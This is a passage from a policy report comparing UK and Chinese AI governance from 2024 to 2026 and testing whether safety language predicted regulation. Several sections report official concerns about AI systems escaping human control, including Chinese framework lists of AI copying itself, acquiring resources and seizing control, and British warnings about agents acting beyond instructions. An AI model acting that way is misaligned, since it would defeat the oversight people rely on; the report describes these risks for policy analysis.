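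Each of the three readings explains a different part of the record. Missing standards explain the postponement, business pressure probably explains some of the additional cuts, and industrial policy explains most of the spending. A second postponement before the December 2027 deadline would considerably strengthen the case that the EU is retreating, particularly if the standards were ready by then.

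## The United Kingdom, 2024–2026: From safety to security and growth

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised legal requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced the promised law, though it had adopted a growth plan, renamed its AI Safety Institute and put a clause on AI into a cybersecurity bill.

### A promise without a bill

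Labour's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, was more cautious, saying that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Euronews, 2024) but announcing no AI bill.

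The law firm found no further detail in the official briefing notes. The best clue to the proposal's contents was Peter Kyle's statement in February 2024, before he became technology secretary, that Labour would legally require AI companies to share their test data. That would have turned the voluntary testing agreed at Bletchley into a duty. The Conservative government had argued for such a duty that same month and then postponed it. The proposal was much narrower than the EU's AI Act because it concerned a few developers and left out uses such as recruitment.

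### The growth plan of January 2025

The government's next major document was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, an independent report by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit. Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted all 50 of its recommendations on the day it came out, 13 January 2025. The UK government (2025) announced that AI would be "unleashed across the UK" and described the plan as a "marked move from the previous government's approach".

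The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), issued by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has three parts: foundations, adoption and "homegrown AI". Safety comes under the first part, in a section on regulation, safety and assurance that follows those on infrastructure, data and skills. In the plan, Clifford recommended that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled growth through AI. A year earlier, the Conservatives had asked regulators to analyse the risks of AI in their sectors.

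| Document | Room for safety | What AI is for | Sovereign capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy (2021) | Governance is one of three pillars | Making Britain a "global AI superpower" within ten years | Not a separate aim; a review of computing needs |
| White paper (2023) | "Safety, security and robustness" is the first of five principles | Innovation that the public trusts | Not a main theme |
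| AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | One section within the part on foundations | Growth and better public services | Public computing power and British AI companies |

Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The emphasis did change, but comparing the plan with the white paper makes the shift look larger than it was, because the white paper was about regulation. The 2021 strategy is a fairer comparison. It was also mainly about growth, but governance was one of its main parts and is no longer one in the plan.

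Clifford's plan used "sovereign" in two ways. The first concerned computing power, which he divided by who controls it. Sovereign computing is owned or allocated by the public sector, domestic computing belongs to private companies in Britain, and international computing comes through agreements with other countries. In its formal response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government promised to expand sovereign computing at least twentyfold by 2030, starting with a supercomputer that would double the capacity available to researchers.

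This sovereignty is modest because officials can decide who uses the machines, but the machines still depend on foreign chips. Most of the £14 billion of private investment that Starmer announced with the plan would buy domestic computing, and most of the money came from Vantage, an American data-centre company.

The second use concerned companies. Clifford wanted Britain to be an "AI maker, not just an AI taker", and proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI that would form joint ventures and spin out new firms, according to the law firm Wiggin. The unit was meant to keep some frontier research in the country and give Britain influence over it. The government set it up in 2025 with up to £500 million. Most of this agenda needed money and planning permission, so ministers could act on it without a new AI law.

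### Paris, Munich and a new name

On 11 February 2025 Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

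Kyle explained the decision to Parliament on 24 February in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said that the institute would concentrate on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech", he said, or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. Other parts of his department would deal with those subjects, partly through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

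Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team in the institute to work with the Home Office, and gave the institute closer links with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence community. The institute would test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights.

Kyle's statement uses "security" 13 times, or 8 times outside the names of organisations. "Safety" appears twice, once in the institute's old name and once in the title of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But Kyle still made a safety argument, citing that report to say that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that the institute would be critical to dealing with both.

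### A narrower remit or a new label?

Kyle maintained that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's work on loss of control supports this claim of continuity. Its 2025 research agenda included autonomous systems, alignment and methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

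The institute also grew, from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 technical specialists in October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). The total does not show how many study malfunction and how many study misuse, but it rules out a general run-down.

The claim of continuity is weaker on bias. In February 2024 the institute published a case study on whether language models gave young people different careers advice according to their class, sex and race. Bias was part of the institute's work, though never the main part, and a year later Kyle placed it outside the institute's focus.

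Moving an issue to another office need not harm work on it if someone there has the authority to act, but *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, suggests that nobody does. The committee credited the government with reducing some risks, "especially around national security", but found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It was most concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Its examples included the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places.

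The committee also criticised developers' freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. The Conservative government had made a similar point in 2024.

### Security and the level of acceptable risk

A deeper objection concerns how a government decides that a system is safe enough. In a 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, compared AI with nuclear power and other safety-critical technologies. In those fields, society first sets a risk threshold, the level of harm it will tolerate, and the maker must then show that the system stays below it.

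Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced this method with looser tests, citing an arms race. Once officials weigh the danger of using a system against the danger of a rival getting it first, almost any level of risk can look acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that safety thresholds fall and national security itself suffers, because the armed forces end up with unreliable systems.

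Their argument is about American military AI and applies to Britain only by analogy, but part of the analogy holds. An institute that works with intelligence agencies on weapons and cyberattacks has good reasons to keep some results secret, but that secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge what risks the government has accepted.

But Britain had no thresholds for acceptable harm, so the renaming cannot have lowered them. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, still puts the lack of such definitions first among ten gaps in British policy. The stronger criticism is that the focus on security made it easier to leave acceptable harm undefined, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not require Parliament to decide how much risk is too much.

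### What happened to the law

In November 2024 Kyle was still promising a bill the following year that would make companies' testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. In February 2025, ten days after the renaming, the Guardian reported that the government had delayed the bill to align itself with the Trump administration. By June, according to the same newspaper, Kyle had put it off until the next parliamentary session and wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

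That session opened with the King's Speech of 13 May 2026. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that an AI bill was "conspicuously absent" and that the government had spread digital measures across many other bills. DSIT's January progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), had still measured success against the growth plan.

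The speech often refers to security, but in a different sense. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) opens with threats to the country's "energy, defence and economic security". In the briefing notes, Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the first bills listed under economic security would nationalise steel companies and build a railway in the north of England. A count of the word "security" in British documents from 2026 would therefore include references to steel policy as well as cyberattacks.

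In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded the science and technology department, which had issued the white paper and the Action Plan. Members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

### Loss of control returns, in a cybersecurity bill

By autumn the government was again discussing loss of control over AI, though Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that Britain must prepare for incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". He did not use the word "safety" in his statement, although such incidents are the central concern of the safety frame.

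Narayan announced several measures:

- a wider programme that uses frontier AI to repair government software, after two pilots dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments;
- plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm;
- work on ways to verify developers' claims about their systems;
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, such as reporting of near misses.

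In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he had no legal power to stop them. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in the same week he called frontier AI a question of national security and of "democratic power".

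Within days the government tabled a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model.

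Labour's original manifesto pledge singled out developers because their models were powerful, whereas the clause would cover them because an essential service depends on them. On Smith's account, a very capable model that no such service uses would seem to fall outside the clause. The clause would also give ministers discretionary powers, which are weaker than a standing duty on every frontier developer to test its models.

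Smith objected that the government had introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them. She also warned that regulation delays access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

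The first complaint is strong, because a power over foreign AI developers deserves more than a late amendment. The figures give the second complaint weaker support. Britain had no AI law when companies held back that 7 per cent, so other causes, such as data protection law or companies' own launch plans, must explain at least some of it. The small four-point gap with the EU comes closer to measuring the harm stricter rules might do.

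### The position in December 2026

The Commons committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of legal powers to examine models, make companies report incidents and halt a release. It acknowledges the institute's expertise but points out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release. Its title and its main argument, that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, resemble the European Commission's 2020 case for regulation.

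On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems.

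In 2023 the Conservatives argued that heavy regulation would discourage innovation in Britain. Reynolds objected to regulation on the grounds that Britain depends on models made elsewhere. The government now cites that dependence both as a reason to spend on sovereign capacity and as a reason against regulation.

How much access Britain would lose is uncertain. The EU's figure of 11 per cent suggests that developers do not abandon a large market because of binding rules. But Britain's market is smaller, and a government's access to products for testing before release is easier to lose than access to products on sale. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and Washington to "retain access" for the institute.

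That access is valuable. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. But as long as access depends on goodwill, ministers have a reason to avoid demands that developers or the American government might resent. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, disagrees with Reynolds and says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee is also collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain will help to secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

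## China, 2025–2026: Development, security and global governance

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so Chinese officials could not have swapped one for the other as British officials did in 2025. Their priorities showed in how they combined *anquan* with "development" (发展, *fazhan*), and in 2025 and 2026 they usually favoured development. Experts under the internet regulator also wrote more about AI escaping human control, but that concern appeared only in non-binding guidance.

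### Development and security

The standard phrase is 统筹发展和安全, "coordinate development and security". The 2023 measures on generative AI use a close variant, 发展和安全并重, which means giving the two equal weight. Xi Jinping explained the reasoning in a 2016 speech on the internet, calling security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security. In October 2025 legislators wrote "coordinate development and security" into Article 3 of the amended Cybersecurity Law.

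The formula doesn't specify what an official should do when the two aims conflict. For example, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, gives priority to both. Its opening principles make AI's innovative development the first priority (第一要务) and the prevention of risk "the starting point and ultimate goal" (出发点和落脚点). The official English version translates *anquan* as "security" beside "development" but mostly as "safety" beside "AI" and "risks".

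Nearly every document mentions both development and *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security"), so the position of the *anquan* passage is a better guide to the balance between them than a word count. Recent metaphors are also a guide. A January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, describes a "security core" (安全内核) that industry must embed in a "development flywheel" (发展飞轮). In this metaphor, safety keeps development going rather than slowing it.

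### The two frameworks compared

TC260 published version 1.0 of its framework on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during China's annual cybersecurity week. Neither version is binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration guided the work and that companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

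| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Two: flaws in the technology, and risks from its use | Three, with "derivative" risks to society and the environment added |
| Number of risks | 26 | Nearly 30 |
| Loss of human control | Last on the list, with one countermeasure | A new governing principle, and emergency shut-off mechanisms |
| Weapons | Help for non-experts | Also names terrorists and AI tools that retrieve documents |
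| Open models | A remedy for fragile supply chains | Also a source of "malicious models" |
| Jobs | Changing views of employment | Falling demand for traditional labour |
| Grading | By a system's features, functions and uses | By use, level of intelligence and scale, in five levels |
| Guidelines | Arranged by who must act | Arranged by stage, from research to use |

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, has two types of risk. Version 2.0 added a third, which covers lost jobs, pressure on electricity, land and water, and harm to education and creativity. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the third type as new, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 already had all three.

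In 2024, TC260 had already described the danger of AI escaping human control, including AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The matching passage in version 2.0, quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), has almost the same list and adds that intelligence might "leap" suddenly and beyond expectation.

The response to this risk changed more. Version 1.0 had pointed only to emergency controls in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Version 2.0 added a principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) and an appendix that starts with human control. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These ideas are still general, but a company could build them.

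Counting uses of 失控 (*shikong*), the Chinese for "loss of control", would overstate concern about rogue AI, because the term also covers other risks. Version 2.0, for example, has a heading on "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the fear is that terrorists will obtain that knowledge. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a system that stops following rules or human wishes and people who lose the ability to manage it.

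Sheehan and Singer slightly overstate the novelty of the weapons provisions. They quote a proposal to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, but version 1.0 already contained it in the same words. The drafters' admission that ordinary broad datasets may contain basic weapons knowledge is new. It makes the exclusion proposal look weaker, because a developer can remove specialist files much more easily than knowledge scattered through general text.

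Chinese companies publish many open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the government has mostly supported them. In 2024 TC260 recommended open-source release to secure supply chains against foreign "coercive measures", but noted that flaws in a base model pass to systems built on it. In 2025 it added that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only countermeasure it proposed was to better assess how flaws spread, which would not stop criminals from retraining a sound model for malicious use.

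Version 1.0 also called for registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed "a certain threshold". This resembled the American and European thresholds for frontier models, but TC260 gave no figure. Version 2.0 has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the system's intelligence and the scale of its use. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading. TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme, so a grade has no legal consequence until a regulator attaches a duty to it.

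### Growth at home and an offer abroad

The government's larger plans devoted less space to safety. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Most of its thirteen points are about innovation, infrastructure, data and helping poorer countries use AI. The tenth, on safety governance, covers risk assessment, graded management and research on making AI easier to explain.

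The principles of the Global AI Governance Action Plan include respect for sovereignty (尊重主权), meaning that each state decides its own rules. Chinese officials use a different phrase, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. Xi called for independent and controllable AI hardware and software at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he also said that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The word 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable") is therefore used both for sovereignty, meaning independence from foreign suppliers, and for safety, meaning control over AI itself.

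In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which called for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The opinions list eight supporting capacities, starting with better models and ending with *anquan*. The safety passage covers ordinary failures such as opaque reasoning, invented facts and algorithmic discrimination, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It does not mention AI escaping human control, but TC260 made preventing this a governing principle three weeks later.

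The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan builds on recommendations that the Party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025. Those recommendations urged the country to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI applications in industry and called for better AI laws, policies and ethical standards. A separate passage listed AI, biology, nuclear technology and space among the new fields in which China must strengthen its national security capacity.

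Officials have since talked mostly about growth. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that they intend to deepen "AI Plus" throughout the plan period. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks over the five years, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. He warned against everyone rushing in at once (一哄而上) and said that China had to deal with AI's effects on employment and income distribution, a concern TC260 had added to its framework the year before.

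### What became binding

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first national law with an article devoted to AI. Under Article 20, the state supports research on AI and algorithms, builds infrastructure for training data and computing, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promotes the application and "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI. The article places these duties on the state (国家), so a company cannot violate it. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, nevertheless called the AI provisions a solid legal basis in an interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Regulators can cite these provisions when they write more detailed rules.

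The clearest new duties on companies concern the labelling of AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies issued the measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025 with a mandatory technical standard. Providers must put a visible or audible mark on generated content that could mislead the public, and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden marks and tell users when a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. People who post such content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels. A user can ask a provider for a file without the visible mark, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

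The Cyberspace Administration published its draft of these measures on 14 September 2024, five days after TC260 called for rules on visible and hidden labels in the first framework. Officials must have been writing both at once, so the framework accurately previewed the measures but did not cause them. The earlier rules on synthetic media had also required some labels.

Version 2.0 warned that people may become emotionally dependent on AI products that behave like humans. After a longer interval, on 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on such services. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, describes them as a response to AI companions and virtual idols. The draft would require providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Three months is still a short time to write a rule from nothing, so the regulator may again have known its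 plans when the framework came out.

Rules for AI are also appearing in sector-specific laws. In August 2026, legislators reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's August *Roundup* (2026).

The commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, belongs to the security and sovereignty frames. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

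Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the ministry finishes the list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal could keep valuable technology out of foreign hands, but it would do little about the misuse of open models that TC260 had described, since criminals could still download them.

### Why write about severe risks?

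The simplest explanation is that Chinese officials and experts have become more worried. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered extreme risks one of the most important additions to version 2.0 of the framework. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival. Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, proposed planning for an AI "Chernobyl accident" with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and backup systems. Weng's paper isn't Party policy, but it shows that the subject has become respectable at the school.

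A more sceptical view is that *anquan* mainly serves political control. Sheehan and Singer, who take the concern about severe risks seriously, agree that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They also point out that human control of AI would in practice mean the Party's control. Version 1.0 lists threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare" among its risks. The link that Guo and Zhang found between *anquan* and "stability" is weak evidence for this view. But political control does not explain the warning about water use, and the passage on the falling value of labour is awkward for a communist party to publish.

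Some of the language is also meant for foreign governments, particularly those that distrust Washington. The official English versions of both frameworks and the principle of sovereignty in the Global AI Governance Action Plan support this reading. When China released that plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese legislators ratified the agreement to establish it on 6 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), officials also said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards and had written guidance on the risks of generative AI with several other countries. The figure of 78 comes from the regulator and is little evidence of how many companies use the standards.

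Diplomacy explains the Action Plan better than it explains the frameworks. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly meetings at which China presented a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. Within four months of version 1.0, the committee had also drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, which would hardly have been necessary if the framework were meant only to impress foreigners.

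The political explanation fits the binding rules best, and the frameworks are good evidence of worry among the experts who advise the regulator. A binding rule that applied to models because they were dangerous, even if the public could not use them, would show that lawmakers share this worry. The 2023 measures still exempt models that the public cannot use, and neither the labelling rules nor the draft rules on companions would cover them. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China currently gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and the main documents of 2026 give little reason to disagree.

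### A general AI law

The State Council's yearly legislative plans show the balance moving in a few words.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 and May 2024 | State Council plans | Prepare to submit a draft AI law (人工智能法草案) |
| May 2025 | State Council plan | Legislative work on AI's healthy development (人工智能健康发展立法工作) |
| May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development (人工智能健康发展综合性立法) |
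| November 2026 | National Development and Reform Commission | Speed up foundational, comprehensive AI legislation (基础性综合性立法) |

The 2025 legislative plan replaced a named AI bill with a looser phrase about "healthy development". The 2026 plan added the word "comprehensive" (综合性) but did not restore the bill's name. "Healthy" suggests some supervision, but the phrase could also describe a law that mostly promotes AI. In its own, cautious plan for 2026, the legislature told the bodies concerned to research and draft the legislation, with a reading "as circumstances permit" (视情安排审议).

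Zhi defended the delay in his interview. He argued that China should first write narrow rules for particular problems, because AI's uses differ so much that a general law might contain little except principles. Court cases and local experiments could then supply material for a single statute. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state-run magazine Liaowang, similarly describes local AI laws as scouting the path for national ones. Zhi wanted legislation to put innovation first and to remove obstacles such as unclear rights over data. He also proposed giving existing duties on algorithm filing and security assessment a higher legal rank, which would strengthen regulation even in a law meant to promote growth.

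Officials have sounded more urgent since the summer. In July the planning body's spokesman promised to speed up work on an AI law. On 3 November another of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said the legislation would provide the main supports, or "four beams and eight pillars" (四梁八柱), of a legal system for AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported his remarks, noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

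Three days later the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most laws, ended its session. Xinhua's November *Roundup* (2026) lists the measures the committee adopted, including laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI. The committee normally reads a bill three times before voting, so even a draft submitted this month would probably not become law until well into 2027.

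## Whether the language predicted the regulation

Most of the strategies are now old enough to compare with what regulators did afterwards. The table does this for eleven documents or promises, covering the 24 months after each one. A text's leading frame is the one behind its main problem and remedy, judged by reading the text and not by counting words. A commitment is more concrete if it names a body that must act, a deadline or a legal duty.

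| Case | Date | Leading frame | Concrete commitment | Status after 24 months | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 13859 | Feb 2019 | Competitiveness | Budget office to issue guidance in 180 days; no duty on companies | Guidance issued 15 months late | No duty on companies |
| US: Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Oct 2022 | Safety | No body, deadline or duty | Rules for agencies' own AI, under a later order | Agency rules rewritten in 2025; no duty on companies |
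| US: Executive Order 14110 | Oct 2023 | Safety, through security powers | Commerce Department to require developers' reports within 90 days | Revoked in Jan 2025 | No federal successor |
| US: AI Action Plan | Jul 2025 | Competitiveness | Many named agencies, few deadlines; duties mainly for grant recipients | Not reached | Some repeals; model testing still voluntary |
| UK: National AI Strategy | Sep 2021 | Competitiveness | White paper by early 2022; no duty | White paper a year late | No AI law |
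| UK: Labour's pledge | Jun–Jul 2024 | Safety | Duties on a few developers; no body or deadline | No bill | No AI bill; powers tabled in a cybersecurity bill |
| UK: AI Opportunities Action Plan | Jan 2025 | Competitiveness, with sovereignty | Twentyfold public computing by 2030; no duty | Not reached | Spending under way; no new duty |
| EU: White paper | Feb 2020 | Safety, with competitiveness | Legal duties for high-risk AI; no date | Bill proposed, not adopted | Act in force; high-risk duties postponed |
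| EU: AI Continent Action Plan | Apr 2025 | Competitiveness, with sovereignty | AI factories; a computing law; consultation on simpler rules | Not reached | AI Act simplified and partly delayed; no computing law in force |
| China: 2017 development plan | Jul 2017 | Competitiveness, with *anquan* | First AI laws and regulations by 2025; contents unspecified | Voluntary principles | Several binding ministry rules |
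| China: general AI law | Jun 2023 | None at first, development from 2025 | State Council to prepare a bill; contents unspecified | Bill no longer named in the plan | No bill submitted |

These documents are among the best known of the decade, so they are not a random sample. They leave out strategies that officials carried out quietly, and laws that no national strategy announced, such as California's SB 53. The cases also overlap, because two rows cover what happened to the AI Act and Biden's order built on the Blueprint.

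Eleven hand-picked cases cannot settle whether language predicts regulation. If governments kept 60 per cent of one kind of commitment and 40 per cent of another, a researcher would need about 97 independent examples of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table can show that a simple rule, such as "safety language leads to safety law", has exceptions, but not how often the rule holds.

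### Did safety language come before binding rules?

Safety was the leading frame in four cases, but only the EU white paper led to duties on companies that still apply. The earliest of those duties, the bans, took effect five years after the white paper. The Blueprint and Labour's pledge have produced no duties on companies. Biden's order contained both the safety language and a legal duty on developers to report, so the language could not predict the duty, which lasted only about a year.

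One of the four safety-led documents led to new binding duties on companies, as did one of the other seven, China's 2017 plan. Counting Biden's order as a success would raise the safety-led figure to two in four, so the comparison is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one judgement.

In late 2026, British ministers sounded more worried about AI while refusing to legislate on it, which shows the risk of relying on vocabulary to predict regulation. On 12 October the AI minister gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Eight weeks later the business secretary rejected an AI law. Constantin notes that his remarks followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

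California passed its frontier AI law two months after the White House published an Action Plan that hardly mentions safety. The federal wording was a good guide to federal requirements for developers in 2025, but not to state requirements.

### Did its loss come before repeal or delay?

In the United States, the repeal came before the change in language. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and signed the order that leaves out "safety" three days later. The useful warning was the Republican Party's pledge, in its July 2024 platform, to repeal Biden's order.

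The EU fits the expected sequence better. The Competitiveness Compass of January 2025 came ten months before the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules and eighteen months before the delay became law. The change in wording was a better guide to the regulation than the Commission's explicit denial, which its spokesperson gave only four months before the proposal, ruling out a pause.

The European Commission's shift towards the language of competitiveness did not predict which AI rules would be delayed. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025, during that shift, and legislators added a ban in 2026. The high-risk rules also lacked technical standards, which would have caused problems whatever the Commission wrote about growth.

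Britain had no AI law to repeal. Ten days after the AI Safety Institute changed its name, the Guardian reported that the promised AI bill had been delayed. The two events were so close together that the same change of mind in government probably explains both.

In China, the AI bill slipped even though safety language persisted. The State Council's legislative plan of May 2025 no longer named an AI law, but *anquan* continued to appear in nearly every major document. American agencies are the opposite exception, since the budget office dropped the label "safety-impacting" in April 2025 but kept most of the duties attached to it.

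### Were specific commitments a better guide than word counts?

Nobody has counted words across all eleven cases, and such counts would mean little because the documents range from a manifesto to a legislative timetable. The leading frame in each case is a rough substitute, but it predicted the regulation poorly.

Specific commitments were better predictors in the limited sense that an office told to produce a particular thing usually did so, though often late. The American budget office took 21 months to issue guidance that was due in six. The British white paper was a year late. Trump's order of January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and they published it on day 181. China's regulators had issued several binding sets of AI rules by the 2025 deadline.

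The pattern has two large exceptions. China's general AI law had a responsible body and a place in an annual plan but was still delayed. Biden's order had a named department, a 90-day deadline and a legal duty, more specifics than any other document in the table, but lasted less than fifteen months. Precision seems to help while the people who gave the instruction remain in charge, but it doesn't stop their successors from revoking it.

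Specific tasks are also often easier. A budget office can write a memo on its own, while a law needs a legislature, so precise language may seem more effective partly because of who has to act next. Congress can also depart from the president's approach. Hine and Floridi found that the law Congress passed soon after Trump's 2019 order was more concerned with ethics than the order was.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while a strategy can hand out money without giving anyone an enforceable right. The AI Act, for example, created duties for high-risk systems that depended on technical standards that did not exist yet.

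Officials also never pursue every recommendation in a long strategy equally, so what they emphasise afterwards may be more informative than the text. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, summed up the Action Plan for a House committee in January 2026 as removing obstacles to innovation, dominating in energy and selling American technology abroad. His summary left out the plan's passages on evaluating models and understanding how they work.

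### How often "trustworthy AI" reached EU law

In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani compared wording with law more directly. Their program searched EUR-Lex for documents dated from January 2018 to 9 April 2025 that contained any of 15 phrases, including "trustworthy AI", "safe AI" and "AI governance", and collected more than 500. They then sorted the documents by year, by institution and by whether they were "actionable" (legally binding) or "preparatory" (such as white papers, reports and opinions).

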